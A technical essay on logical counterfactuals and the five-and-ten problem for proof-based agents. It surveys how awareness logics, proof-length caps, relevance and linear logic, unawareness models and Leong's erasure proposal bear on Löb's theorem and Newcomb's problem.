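The same work shows why we might not want to block Löb's theorem everywhere. It uses the bounded theorem to analyse DupocBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When DupocBot plays against a copy of itself, the statement that the copy cooperates is self-fulfilling, like s, and the theorem guarantees that both copies cooperate if the search is long enough. If we hid that statement from them, both would defect. An awareness set does not distinguish harmful self-fulfilling beliefs from useful ones.

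### Giving up introspection instead

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Seth Ahrenbach leaves the agent's vocabulary alone and changes the axioms of belief. He calls an agent reflective if it can have beliefs about self-referential sentences, such as one equivalent to "the agent does not believe this sentence". He claims that the standard logics become inconsistent for such agents. The main ones are:

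- S5, the usual logic of knowledge. What the agent knows is true, and it has negative introspection, from which positive introspection follows.
- S4, Hintikka's logic of knowledge, which keeps truth and positive introspection but drops negative introspection.
- KD45, the usual logic of belief. The agent never believes a contradiction, and it has both kinds of introspection.

All three also have necessitation and distribution, so once self-referential sentences are available, Löb's theorem follows. The logic of knowledge has Kp → p as an axiom for every p, where Kp means "the agent knows p". This axiom is the premise of Löb's theorem, so the agent knows every p, including contradictions. For belief, KD45 proves that the agent does not believe p when p is a contradiction. Since p is false, this is equivalent to "if the agent believes p, then p", so by Löb's theorem the agent also believes the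 contradiction.

The claim matters for awareness logics because many of them give implicit belief the KD45 axioms. Our reading of B as provability avoids the inconsistency, since arithmetic does not prove its own consistency.

Someone could reply that the standard logics have no self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach answers that people can reason about such sentences, and that logicians already add them when they introduce common knowledge, which amounts to "p is true, and everyone knows this sentence". The second part of his answer is weak, because logicians routinely add common knowledge to S5 without contradiction. The self-referential sentences that cause trouble are different, because the agent's believing them counts against them or triggers some further claim.

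Ahrenbach's remedy is to drop positive introspection. He offers two logics, which both keep the truth of knowledge, the consistency of belief, and the principle that knowledge implies belief. They differ in one axiom:

- Reasonable Belief: if the agent believes p, it does not believe that it doesn't know p.
- Supported Belief: if the agent believes p, it does not know that it doesn't know p.

The second is weaker, because the agent believes everything it knows. Ahrenbach rejects a stronger axiom, under which the agent believes that it knows whatever it believes, because that axiom would bring back positive introspection.

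The work is a preprint in an unfinished state, with a placeholder where a second author's name should be, and its central claim does not hold for knowledge. Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, states a theorem that Richard Montague published in 1963: if we add to Peano arithmetic a knowledge predicate that satisfies the truth axiom and necessitation, the result is inconsistent. Both of Ahrenbach's logics keep these two principles for K. Take a sentence δ that is equivalent to "the agent does not know δ":

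1. δ ↔ not Kδ. Self-reference supplies δ.
2. Kδ → δ. The truth axiom.
3. not Kδ. If Kδ were true, δ would be true by line 2, and then Kδ would be false by line 1.
4. δ. From lines 1 and 3.
5. Kδ. Necessitation, from line 4. This contradicts line 3.

The argument uses neither introspection nor distribution. Ahrenbach has shown that Löb's theorem is not derivable in his logics, but a logic can avoid the theorem and still be inconsistent with self-reference. His counterexample to the theorem illustrates this. It uses a world where the agent considers only that world possible. In such a world, the agent believes a sentence exactly when the sentence is true, so no sentence there can be equivalent to "the agent does not believe this sentence".

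Weakening necessitation may not be enough either. *Montague's Paradox without Necessitation* (2016) derives the contradiction without that rule by assuming that the equivalence in line 1 is necessary, which for an agent would mean that it knows the equivalence.

Other writers question the assumption that the agent knows each instance of Kp → p, which is used in a related paradox that David Kaplan and Montague published in 1960. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) regards this as the questionable assumption and gives the example of a mathematician who accepts that whatever she knows is true, but doubts that this can be proved mathematically. Löb's theorem gives a similar result for arithmetic, which proves □p → p (if p is provable, then p) only when it proves p. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) also traces the paradox to a knower who knows its own truthfulness.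 Gorbow keeps necessitation and closure under implication, and restates the truth axiom with a separate truth predicate that obeys weaker rules.

Ahrenbach's diagnosis works better for belief. No axiom requires beliefs to be true, so the argument about δ does not apply to the belief operator on its own. A model with two worlds shows this. In each world the agent considers only the other world possible, and some sentence is true in the first world and false in the second. The agent therefore does not believe the sentence in the first world but does believe it in the second, so in both worlds the sentence is equivalent to "the agent does not believe this sentence". The agent's beliefs are consistent and closed under implication in both worlds.

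Suppose we keep only this belief operator and build an agent that takes the 5 if it believes s. We could no longer derive s from "if the agent believes s, then s", so the self-fulfilling argument for the 5 would fail. We can't get this result for a proof-based agent by deleting an axiom, because provability in arithmetic has positive introspection. The agent's beliefs would have to come from something other than proof. Ahrenbach accepts a limit of this kind, presenting his logics as models of human-like agents dealing with the external world and as a complement to Critch's programs, whose world is mathematical.

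Even then, the belief operator is closed under consequence. If a reliable predictor tells the agent that it will take the 5, the derivation at the start of this section applies again, and the agent comes to believe a10 → u0. This happens even if we add an awareness set that leaves out "not a10".

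## Restricting the steps of reasoning

Filtering conclusions fails because an agent can still use a banned formula to derive a permitted one. A stricter design requires every line of a proof to belong to the awareness set. Let Dp mean that p has such a proof. Explicit belief as we have used it, Xp, requires only the last line to belong to the set.

Suppose Zoe hears a hen in a yard she can't see, and her premises are h (there is a hen) and h → e (if there is a hen, there are eggs). Under Fagin and Halpern's definition, she believes e as soon as she considers it. Under the stricter definition, she must also consider h and h → e, because her proof of e uses them. Kubono and Tojo's exam student also doesn't know the answer under the stricter definition, even though the question contains it, because the student never thinks of the rule about exterior angles.

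### Related systems

In Kurt Konolige's deduction model, from the 1980s, an agent has a base set of sentences and some rules of inference. The agent believes whatever it can derive from the base set with those rules, which may be too weak to derive every logical consequence. Our design is a deduction model whose only rule is a limited modus ponens, which derives q from p and p → q only if all three are in the awareness set.

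Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis added time with step logic, in which an agent forms its beliefs at each step by applying its rules once to its beliefs from the previous step. The agent reaches a conclusion that needs three rounds of inference only at the third step, so an action can remain an open option until the agent reaches a conclusion that rules it out.

Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi introduced algorithmic knowledge, which is more general. The agent has an algorithm and explicitly knows p if the algorithm answers "yes" when given p. The algorithm could be a limited search for proofs that use only permitted lines, but it could also be a lookup table, so the definition alone doesn't determine which beliefs occur together.

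*Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (Lorini 2018) starts from a stored base of explicit beliefs, much like Giordani's database. The agent considers a state possible if every formula in its base is true there. It implicitly believes whatever is true in every such state that fits the agents' common ground. In Lorini's example, an agent's base contains p but not q, and the common ground includes p → q, so the agent believes q only implicitly. To model reasoning, we would have to add a rule for how derived formulas enter the base.

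In *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, Lorini and Song make awareness atom-generated, which means that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when all the basic sentences in it occur in the agent's base. An agent that stores a10 → u10 is therefore aware of "not a10", so this kind of awareness cannot enforce a ban on "not a10", although we could still keep it out of the base.

Fernández-Fernández and Velázquez-Quesada, in *Awareness of and awareness that*, treat inference as an action the agent performs. They distinguish being aware of a formula, which means considering it, from being aware that it is true, which means having accepted it. Explicit knowledge requires both, which answers Giordani's objection about the person looking for a proof. The agent can come to accept q by modus ponens only if it explicitly knows both p and p → q.

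An agent can lose knowledge of its own ignorance by making an inference. For example, it can know p and p → q, and explicitly know that it has not accepted q. Once it infers q, it no longer knows this, because it is no longer true. An agent that knows it has not yet concluded which bill it will take could lose that knowledge in the same way.

Fernández-Fernández and Velázquez-Quesada represent an accepted formula by the set of worlds in which it is true, so we need some care when applying their models to the two bills. Suppose there are only two worlds, one where the agent takes the 5 and gets 5, and one where it takes the 10 and gets 10. Then a5, "not a10" and a10 → u0 are all true in the first world and false in the second, so an agent that accepts one of them accepts all three without performing any inference. To distinguish the three formulas, we have to add worlds in which the programs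 don't behave as written, such as one where the agent takes neither bill and one where it takes the 10 and gets nothing.

### Getting around the ban

Let us return to proofs as lists of formulas, and suppose that the awareness set contains every formula except "not a10". The agent learns a5, perhaps from a predictor. If the theory lets us use any tautology as a line, the agent can reason as follows:

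1. a5. This is what the agent has learned.
2. not (a5 and a10). The agent returns only one number.
3. a5 → (not (a5 and a10) → (a10 → u0)). This is a tautology, because the first two conditions rule out a10.
4. not (a5 and a10) → (a10 → u0). Modus ponens, from lines 1 and 3.
5. a10 → u0. Modus ponens, from lines 2 and 4.

Requiring the set to be closed under subformulas wouldn't help, because "not a10" is neither a line of this proof nor part of a line. Agent A does not need this detour, because its proof of s, the sentence "(a5 → u5) and (a10 → u0)", contains "not a10" only inside longer formulas.

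We could also ban the tautology on line 3, but other formulas would do the same job. In fact, no finite list of banned formulas prevents the agent from deriving anything that isn't on the list, provided that the only axioms on the list are tautologies. To see why, take any proof whose conclusion is permitted, and choose a tautology c that is longer than every banned formula. Then replace each line L with c → L:

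- If L is a tautology, c → L is one too.
- If L is another axiom, write L, then the tautology L → (c → L), and derive c → L.
- If L came from K and K → L, we already have c → K and c → (K → L). The tautology (c → (K → L)) → ((c → K) → (c → L)) then gives c → L in two steps.

Finally, we add c as a line and derive the original conclusion from it. Every line except that conclusion and the permitted axioms contains c and is therefore too long to be on the list.

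So for a finite ban, Dp is true exactly when p is provable and not on the list, which is the condition for Xp. The theory can prove that this method of rewriting proofs works, so the results for hidden conclusions also apply to finite bans. Whether we permit s or ban it, the agent chooses wrongly in one of the two universes.

### Banning a whole family of formulas

An infinite ban can do more. We could ban every formula that the theory proves equivalent to "not a10", but no program can decide which formulas these are. For any formula r, the formula "(not a10) ↔ r" is provably equivalent to "not a10" exactly when r is provable. A program that could decide which formulas are banned could therefore decide which formulas are theorems of arithmetic, which is impossible.

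An agent with an oracle for provability could use this ban and would choose well in both universes. Any two theorems are provably equivalent, so if "not a10" were provable, the ban would cover every line of every proof. The agent would then believe nothing and take the 10 by default, so arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. Therefore "not a10" is not provable, and the ban covers no theorems. In the original universe, every sentence that would make the agent take the 5 implies "not a10", so none is provable and the agent takes the 10. In the swapped universe, s follows from the code and the agent takes the 5. The ban amounts to a chicken rule, because it would make the agent take the 10 if arithmetic proved that the agent wouldn't.

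A program can easily enforce a ban based on the form of a formula. Suppose we ban every line that mentions both actions, and let the agent compare its two conditionals separately. The payoffs still connect the actions:

1. a5. This is again what the agent has learned.
2. a5 → u5. From U's code.
3. u5. Modus ponens.
4. not (u5 and u10). There is only one payoff.
5. not u10. From lines 3 and 4.
6. a10 → u10. From U's code.
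7. a10 → u0. From lines 5 and 6, which together rule out a10.

The tautologies behind lines 5 and 7 also mention at most one action each. Lines 2 and 6 are the conditionals the agent needs in order to choose, so we can't remove them.

To close this route as well, we could allow a10 only in the three conditionals that run directly from a10 to a payoff. Modus ponens could then never produce a10 → u0, because it would need a longer line that contains this conditional. The agent could believe a conditional about the 10 only if we supplied it as a premise. It could not work out what the 10 pays when this takes several steps, such as when the payoff is the sum of two amounts. It also could not use the fact that a copy takes the 10 if and only if the agent does.

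### Capping the length of proofs

A cap on proof length doesn't necessarily prevent A's mistake, because the mistake doesn't need an endless regress in which the agent proves that it proves that it proves something. A self-referential sentence like ψ replaces the regress, and its proof has a fixed number of steps. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* describes how one might expect a cap to cut off the same kind of regress between two copies of DupocBot, but they cooperate when the cap is high enough.

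Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Suppose a theory proves, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of length at most f(k), then p(k) is true. Then there is a threshold k̂ such that the theory proves p(k) for every k above k̂.

The function f must be computable, and it must eventually exceed every fixed multiple of the logarithm of k. The logarithm appears because writing down k takes about log k symbols, and k has to be written several times in the argument. The hypothesis must also have a single proof that covers every k, since the lengths of separate proofs could grow without limit. Critch (2019), in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, presents the result as one about systems with limited resources, such as theorem provers and software that verifies other programs.

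Suppose agent A has a cap of k, and let s(k) be the sentence s about this version of A. We can prove from A's code, for all k at once, that if s(k) has a proof of length at most k, then A takes the 5 and s(k) is true. Here f(k) = k, which grows much faster than log k, so s(k) is provable for every k above the threshold. Its proof is the general proof with a particular k filled in, so its length grows only slowly with k. When k is large enough, the proof fits within the cap and A takes the 5.

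A limit on the length of each line doesn't help either. Suppose the awareness set contains all formulas of at most n symbols, with no limit on the number of lines. Any proof of total length at most n uses only such formulas, so if s(n) has a proof that short, the agent can find it and takes the 5. This is again the hypothesis of Critch's theorem, with f(n) = n. For large n, s(n) therefore has a proof so short that all its lines are in the set.

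In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, a blog post about the theorem, Critch concludes that "infinite computational resources are not to blame" for this kind of behaviour. He also suspects it could appear in reasoning systems outside formal logic, though the theorem doesn't show this.

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, objects that k̂ might be a nonstandard number, larger than every ordinary one. An agent that reasons in first-order arithmetic cannot rule out such numbers, and no real program could run for that many steps. But as Stevens states the theorem, we claim from outside the theory that k̂ exists, and our claim is about ordinary numbers. The agent also searches through ordinary proofs, even though its theory cannot rule out nonstandard numbers. The objection therefore fails, although an ordinary number can still be too large for any computer.

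Nobody seems to know how large k̂ is in practice. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how long the proof of the conclusion must be, given the length of the proof of the hypothesis. An explicit polynomial bound would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". The same work also proposes establishing one of the conditions of Critch's theorem for a specific proof system, and tabulating the smallest cap at which two given agents cooperate. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) calls for a version of provability logic that tracks proof lengths, which would let us calculate such thresholds for many agents.

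A low cap could therefore protect A. But in the swapped universe A needs to find the honest proof of s, so the cap must allow that proof and exclude the spurious one. Like looking for short proofs first, this fails when U is hard enough to analyse, because the honest proof is then longer than the spurious one and no cap gives the right answer in both universes.

### Relevance logic

All these restrictions leave the rules of classical logic in place, including the step from "not a10" to a10 → u0. Relevance logic, which Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap developed from the late 1950s, drops this step. In relevance logic, p → q holds only if we can use p in deriving q. Relevance logic also drops the inference from "p or q" and "not p" to q, because anyone who accepts both p and "not p" could use that inference to derive any q.

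Suppose A searches for conditionals of this stricter kind, and we treat the actions and payoffs as basic sentences. The theory can no longer derive s from a5, so Löb's theorem lacks the premise it needs. The agent can learn that it won't take the 10 without concluding that taking it would pay nothing. In the swapped universe, a10 → u0 still follows from U's code, because that derivation uses a10. This approach would suit a design based on Joyce's view.

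The protection fails if the actions and payoffs are numbers. Suppose that A() = 5, and assume for the sake of argument that A() = 10:

1. 5 = 10, because both equal A().
2. 0 = 5, by subtracting 5 from each side.
3. 0 = 10, from lines 1 and 2.
4. U() = 10, from the assumption and U's code.
5. U() = 0, from lines 3 and 4.

The derivation uses the assumption that A() = 10 to reach U() = 0, so "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" meets the stricter standard. Robert Meyer's relevant arithmetic, which keeps the usual axioms about numbers but changes the conditional in them, permits each step. The theory can therefore derive s from a5 again, this time without a vacuous conditional.

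Most of the Löbian part of the argument also works in relevance logic. The proof of Löb's theorem uses modus ponens, chains conditionals together and uses a premise more than once, all of which relevance logic allows. If the three conditions on provability still hold for relevance logic's conditional, a program that returns 5 when it finds a proof that it returns 5 will still return 5.

Even where the change works, it blocks some useful inferences. An agent that knows the 10 is in one of two drawers and finds the first one empty can't conclude by logic alone that the 10 is in the second. Friedman and Meyer showed that relevant arithmetic also fails to prove some theorems of Peano arithmetic.

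### Linear logic

The derivation of U() = 0 uses the assumption A() = 10 twice, on lines 1 and 4. Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced, doesn't allow this because it drops contraction, the rule that lets us use a premise more than once. It also drops weakening, the rule that lets us leave a premise unused. Lincoln, Shankar and colleagues describe linear logic in *Decision Problems for Propositional Linear Logic* as a refinement of classical logic that keeps track of resources. For example, if a coin buys a ticket, we can derive a ticket from a coin, but we no longer have the coin.

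Dropping contraction also blocks the proof of Löb's theorem. Line 12 of that proof derives □ψ → □s by using □ψ twice, once to obtain □□ψ and once to obtain □□ψ → □s. But linear logic has an operator that marks a formula as reusable, and facts about arithmetic seem to qualify, since a proof of ψ can be cited more than once. If we mark □ψ as reusable, line 12 is valid again.

Linear logic can also describe the choice itself. Start stands for being about to choose. One rule exchanges Start for 5 dollars, and another exchanges it for 10. Either exchange uses up Start, so the agent can make only one. The agent looks for a proof that leads from Start to as much money as possible and uses that proof as a plan. It compares two possible proofs, so it needs no conditional about the bill it leaves behind. When the agent acts, and not before, the exchange also produces a reusable statement that the agent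 took that bill. This statement connects the choice to the agent's code, because it implies that the program returned the matching number.

Spurious reasoning comes back if the agent becomes certain beforehand that its program returns 5. A plan to take the 10 then leads to a contradiction, and in this formulation a contradiction proves anything, including a payoff of a million dollars. If the agent follows the plan with the highest provable payoff, it takes the 10, so its certainty was mistaken. If it instead notices first that the 10 provably pays nothing, it may take the 5 and make the certainty correct. Trying the highest payoff first, as in Benson-Tilsen's strategy, protects the agent, and this doesn't require linear logic.

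The formulation has other advantages. It needs no unlimited search for proofs, handles a series of decisions neatly, and works for agents that don't know their own code. But avoiding the five-and-ten problem is weak evidence that a formalism treats counterfactuals well, because most formalisms that don't use the material conditional for counterfactuals avoid the problem.

We could try to get more protection by limiting the agent to one use of the fact that its program returns 10. This might break some self-referential chains of reasoning. However, an agent whose payoff depends on an exact copy needs that fact twice, once for its own action and once for the copy's. With only one use, it could not connect the two actions.

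## Leaving out the description of one's own program

The argument that makes agent A take the 5 starts from a premise about what A's code does with a proof. The first two designs kept that premise and tried to stop the agent from using it. A third design removes the premise by giving the agent a vocabulary that covers its actions and their payoffs, but not the program that chooses between those actions.

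### A model with two levels

For the two bills, five basic sentences are enough: a5, a10, u0, u5 and u10. Let T be a theory whose axioms are that the agent takes exactly one bill, that there is exactly one payoff, and that a5 → u5 and a10 → u10. T contains no arithmetic, so it cannot describe programs at all. The new agent looks for proofs in T:

```
AV():
    for each sentence t of the form
        "(a5 → payoff is x) and (a10 → payoff is y)",  x and y in {0, 5, 10}:
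            if T proves t and x > y:  return 5
    return 10
```

A model in the style of Heifetz, Meier and Schipper shows what this agent knows, using a rich space that describes the agent's program and a poor space that leaves it out. AV will turn out to take the 10. B is some other program, which takes the 5.

| State | Space | Program | Action | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r10 | rich | AV | takes the 10 | 10 |
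| r5 | rich | B | takes the 5 | 5 |
| p10 | poor | no description | takes the 10 | 10 |
| p5 | poor | no description | takes the 5 | 5 |

The projection deletes the program, so it maps r10 to p10 and r5 to p5. In each of the four states, the agent considers both p5 and p10 possible. We can work out the action from the program, but the agent cannot.

Schipper (2013), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, sets out the conditions that such a model has to meet. The main ones are:

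- Confinement: the states the agent considers possible all belong to one space, which is no richer than the space of the state it is in. Here they are both in the poor space.
- Generalised reflexivity: the agent does not rule out the state it is in, or that state's projection. Here it rules out neither p5 nor p10.
- Stationarity: in every state it considers possible, the agent would consider the same states possible. This holds because all four states have the same set.
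- Projections preserve ignorance: at a state's projection, the agent neither knows nor is aware of anything new. Again, the set is the same.
- Projections preserve knowledge: at the projection, the agent still knows whatever it knew before, if the poorer space can express it. This holds for the same reason.

Every poor state must be the projection of some rich state, so the model must include B. If AV were the only program in the rich space, p10 would be the only poor state, and the agent would know that it takes the 10. The agent can consider an action possible only if the model includes a program that takes it.

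Both a5 → u5 and a10 → u10 are true at p5 and p10, so the agent believes them. It does not believe a10 → u0, which is false at p10, so T does not prove s, the sentence "(a5 → u5) and (a10 → u0)". The other two sentences with x greater than y contain a5 → u10, which is false at p5, so T does not prove them either. AV therefore takes the 10.

In the swapped universe, T has a10 → u0 as an axiom instead of a10 → u10. T then proves s, and AV takes the 5. B must now be a program that takes the 10. In both universes the agent is aware of both actions and has no belief about whether it will take either one, so the design passes the first four of our five tests. Benson-Tilsen's agent would also choose well if it used T, whatever its search order, because T proves only one payoff for each action.

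### Missing words and missing information

Belardinelli and Schipper show why it is not enough for the agent to keep its code in memory without considering it. They give the agent a second set of possible states, which represents its implicit knowledge and lies in the same space as the state the agent is in. They prove that projecting this set into the agent's own vocabulary gives exactly the states it explicitly considers possible. If AV implicitly knew its code, the second set at r10 would contain only r10. The projection would then contain only p10, so AV would explicitly know that it takes the 10.

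In one of their examples, an agent implicitly knows two unrelated facts, p and q, but is aware only of p. The hidden knowledge of q is harmless because q has no bearing on p, so it doesn't affect what the agent explicitly knows about p. A program's code is different because it does have a bearing on the program's action.

In *Awareness Logic*, Belardinelli and Rendsvig (2020) reach the same result by a different construction. They start with one model in the full vocabulary and make a copy of it for each smaller vocabulary. If the agent considers only one world possible in the full model, it considers only one possible in each copy. *Interactive Unawareness Revisited* also builds the agent's poorer possibilities as copies of its richer ones. When we translate our two-level model by Belardinelli and Rendsvig's method, the agent is implicitly uncertain whether it runs AV or B. Deleting words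 does not create uncertainty, so the design must also remove information.

Unawareness contributes little to the good choice, because an agent that had words for both programs but no information about which one it runs would also leave both actions open. The two agents still differ under Schipper's definition of unawareness in terms of preferences. An agent is unaware of an event if its preferences depend neither on what it would receive if the event happened nor on what it would receive if it did not. AV would therefore be indifferent to a prize for running AV, while a merely uncertain agent might want it.

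The same point applies if we add arithmetic to T, which the agent would need to work out complicated payoffs. Arithmetic can describe every program, including the agent's own. But without the statement "my action is the output of this program", which we can call the linking statement, nothing in the theory connects that program to the sentences a5 and a10. Making either one true therefore contradicts no axiom, and the theory proves neither.

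### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem shows a drawback of the design. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicts that the agent will take only that box, and otherwise leaves the box empty. A second box always contains $1,000. The agent can take only the closed box or both boxes.

| | Prediction: one box | Prediction: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
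| Agent takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the agent's program. An agent that knows its own code can prove that the copy will make the same choice it does, so the prediction will match its choice. Without the linking statement, the agent cannot prove this. As far as it can tell, all four combinations of prediction and choice are possible, and taking both boxes pays 1,000 more whatever the prediction. If the agent chooses the action that pays more under either prediction, it takes both boxes. The copy does the same, so the predictor expects this and the agent gets 1,000.

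If we now give the agent a bare premise, m, that the prediction matches its choice, only two outcomes remain. Taking one box pays 1,000,000 and taking both pays 1,000, so the agent takes one box. Without m, the design fails our fifth test, which requires it to preserve the ways other things depend on the agent's choice.

Who supplies m? A designer could add it by hand, but only after doing the reasoning that we wanted the agent to do.

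The two-level model seems to give the agent this knowledge automatically. Suppose that in one rich state the agent runs AV and takes one box, in the other it runs B and takes both, and the predictor is right each time. Deleting the programs leaves two poor states in which the prediction still matches the choice, so the agent knows m without knowing why it is true. Because projections must preserve knowledge, a predictor that knows the agent's choice in the rich states also knows it in the poor ones, so the agent knows that the predictor knows.

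In *Unawareness of Theorems*, unlike in Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's model, being unaware of a theorem can impair an agent's reasoning about what others know. By that standard, an agent with no idea how anyone could work out its choice shouldn't be certain that the predictor has done so.

The value m came from our choice of rich states. We assumed that if the agent ran B, the predictor would run a copy of B. Suppose instead that the predictor runs a stored copy of AV, whichever program the agent runs. Then in the second rich state, the agent takes both boxes while the prediction is one box, so the agent expects 1,001,000 from taking both. The framework's conditions allow either model, and they don't specify what else to change when we imagine the agent running a different program.

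Another part of the agent could know the code and pass m on whenever it finds a proof of it, but m can then be true only because the agent acts on it, just as a10 → u0 was true only because agent A took the 5. Suppose the predictor always predicts one box, without examining anyone, and the part that makes the choice has no information about how the predictor works. If the other part proves m and passes it on, the agent takes one box, which makes m true. So □m → m, and by Löb's theorem m is provable. The agent therefore takes one box and gets 1,000,000, when taking both would have paid 1,001,000.

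Even when the prediction does depend on the agent, m is safe only if the agent has neither its own code nor the predictor's. If the theory specifies which program the predictor runs, adding m amounts to adding the linking statement for that program. Consider an agent that takes both boxes if it can prove that they pay more, and otherwise takes one. Let s′ be the sentence "if I take both boxes the payoff is 1,000, and if I take one the payoff is 0". If s′ has a proof, the agent takes both boxes, the copy does too, and the payoff is 1,000. The half of s′ about taking one box is then vacuously true. So □s′ → s′, and by Löb's theorem s′ is provable. The agent therefore takes both boxes and gets 1,000, which is the five-and-ten problem with larger sums.

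### Erasing what one will do

Chris Leong's forum post *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) defends a similar omission on philosophical grounds. Leong wants to compare only alternatives that are consistent throughout, unlike those in causal decision theory, which change the action but leave the agent's past alone. If you actually defect in a prisoner's dilemma, the alternative in causal decision theory is someone who is disposed to defect until the moment of choice and then magically cooperates.

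A consistent alternative needs a different agent and different predictions to match. Leong suggests finding another function that gives the other output and substituting it wherever the world depends on the original. B was the substitute in the two-level model. Leong says the new function should resemble the original in certain ways but does not yet say which, so his proposal leaves open the same question as the rich states did.

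If we know everything about an agent and its world, only one course of events is consistent with what we know. Leong regards the question of what the agent should do as trivial in that case. To make the question nontrivial, we erase some of our knowledge until more than one course of events is consistent with what remains.

In the five-and-ten problem, knowing that you maximise money implies that you take the 10. Leong therefore has you forget everything about yourself except that you follow one of the strategies "take the 5 with probability p and the 10 otherwise", all of which are possible. The expected payoff of each is 10 − 5p, so the best choice is p = 0. Unlike agents in some other designs, you don't have to act at random occasionally to keep both actions possible.

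Leong's main example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the large box is transparent. The predictor fills it only if it predicts that the agent will leave the second box on seeing the money. An agent that sees the 1,000,000 can therefore infer that it will take one box. Leong erases both the decision and the sight of the money. What remains is consistent with agents that see a full box, take only that box and get 1,000,000, and with agents that see an empty box, take both and get 1,000.

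Erasing too much causes a problem when further choices follow. Suppose that agents who take one box can then choose between 1,000 and 2,000 dollars, while those who take both can choose between nothing and 10 million. If we have also forgotten that the agent maximises money, taking one box no longer has a definite payoff. Leong solves this by comparing policies that cover all three decisions. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the 10 million, for a total of 10,001,000 dollars.

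Demski, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Garrabrant, objected in the comments on Leong's post that this sounds like something a decision theorist does to a problem, whereas an agent has to judge its actions for itself. He also argued that the question still has meaning once the agent can infer its action. Suppose a predictor cooks you a dinner that it predicts you will eat. You should refuse dishes you dislike, even though being served one implies that you will eat it. Because you would refuse, the predictor never serves you one. Leong answered that we should describe this as a program's response to an input that represents an impossible situation, and that we can combine this approach with erasure.

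They disagreed most sharply over how much the proposal achieves. Leong claimed that a criterion for what to erase would solve the problem of logical counterfactuals "for free". Demski replied that one could equally say that a theory of logical counterfactuals would solve decision theory for free, and that forgetting "has so many free parameters" that it hardly reduces the problem. Leong pointed out that deontology and virtue ethics also have many free parameters, and that his work was at a very early stage. He conceded that "for free" was a slight exaggeration, because we would still have to justify caring about consistent alternatives, but he thought this would be easier than justifying caring about inconsistent ones.

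In another comment, a reader asked why there should be any way to decide what to forget other than working through each problem by hand, which requires an outside view that the agent lacks. Leong admitted he had not spent much time on the question. He said he would be pleased if erasure only explained our intuitions in cases worked by hand, because that would show what we had been assuming.

Demski's objection seems right about agents, as Newcomb's problem shows. Two of the free parameters, whether to keep m and what the predictor does when the agent is different, determine whether the agent gets 1,000,000 or 1,000. In reply, Leong defends the proposal as an explanation of what makes a choice good, which is a different aim from building an agent.

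### The boundary between agent and world

The idea of leaving something out also came up in a discussion of agent A. A reader described imagining two actions, one worth 10 and one worth nothing, and choosing the first. With more thought, the reader would have noticed that imagining the second action leads to a contradiction, because someone determined to get the most would never take it. They don't notice because they are "selectively blind" to certain details. Demski agreed that many people share this intuition, but said the problem is to formalise this blindness so that it reliably gives good results.

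AV attempts this, but it relies on a boundary that the five-and-ten problem was designed to exclude. The universe program U calls the agent's program by name, and someone has to replace that call with the basic sentences a5 and a10 before AV can determine what each bill pays. As Demski and Garrabrant argued, drawing this boundary is most of the difficulty.

In the comments on Leong's post, Demski describes a decision problem as a world with a hole in it, where the decision theorist will put an agent. Once in place, the agent faces a fully specified universe, and Demski's version of the problem requires it to know and reason about its own code. AV does not meet this requirement, because it still sees a world with a hole in place of the agent.

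One defence of AV is that the boundary does not have to be physical. The agent can be an ordinary part of the world, and its theory can contain arithmetic and describe any number of programs, as long as the theory lacks the linking statement. But someone still has to mark each place where the agent's choice affects the world. The five-and-ten problem has one such place, while Newcomb's problem has two, the boxes and the predictor, and marking only the boxes gives the wrong answer. Searching the world for the agent's source code would not find every such place, because a predictor might run a differently written program that provably gives the same output.

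Some payoffs also depend on more than the action. Leong considers a problem in which the reward depends on whether a program outputs A or B and on whether it runs for a long or short time. He counts the problem as fair in a limited sense if some program can work out the four rewards and still finish in time to get the best one. An agent without any description of its program could not work out whether it had time to keep thinking.

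### If the agent learns its code

An agent that starts out ignorant of its program may later discover it. In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) split such a discovery into two steps, in which the agent first becomes aware of a statement and then learns whether it is true.

In the two-level model, the first step moves the agent's possibilities from p5 and p10 to r5 and r10. The agent now has words for both programs but doesn't know which it runs, so it still considers both actions possible. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) has a similar notion for games. A game with more awareness preserves a player's information if the player considers the same positions possible as before, or copies of them. For a proof-based agent, this step adds vocabulary but no axioms, so the agent can't prove anything new about the bills.

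The second step rules out one of the two rich states, and with it one of the actions. Its effect on the choice depends on which theory the agent uses:

- If the program always searches T and stores everything else separately, it still takes the 10, even if another part of it has predicted this. But it also cannot use its code to work out that a predictor's output matches its own.
- If the program adds what it learns to the theory it searches, and the theory contains arithmetic, then the linking statement makes it agent A again. With a long enough search, it takes the 5.

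A program of the second kind is safe only if it learns its own code after choosing, so it may not stay safe if it has to choose again. In *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, the players' strategies determine what they discover, and their awareness can grow but not shrink. An agent that discovered its program in one round would therefore need some other protection in the next.

The agent might also know that it is missing something, without knowing what. Halpern and Piermont represent this with "shadow propositions", which stand in for facts that the agent cannot describe. Suppose q stands in for a fact about the agent's program. The agent considers two states possible, one where q is true and it takes the 5, and one where q is false and it takes the 10. It knows that something determines its action, but since it doesn't know whether q is true, it considers both actions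 possible.

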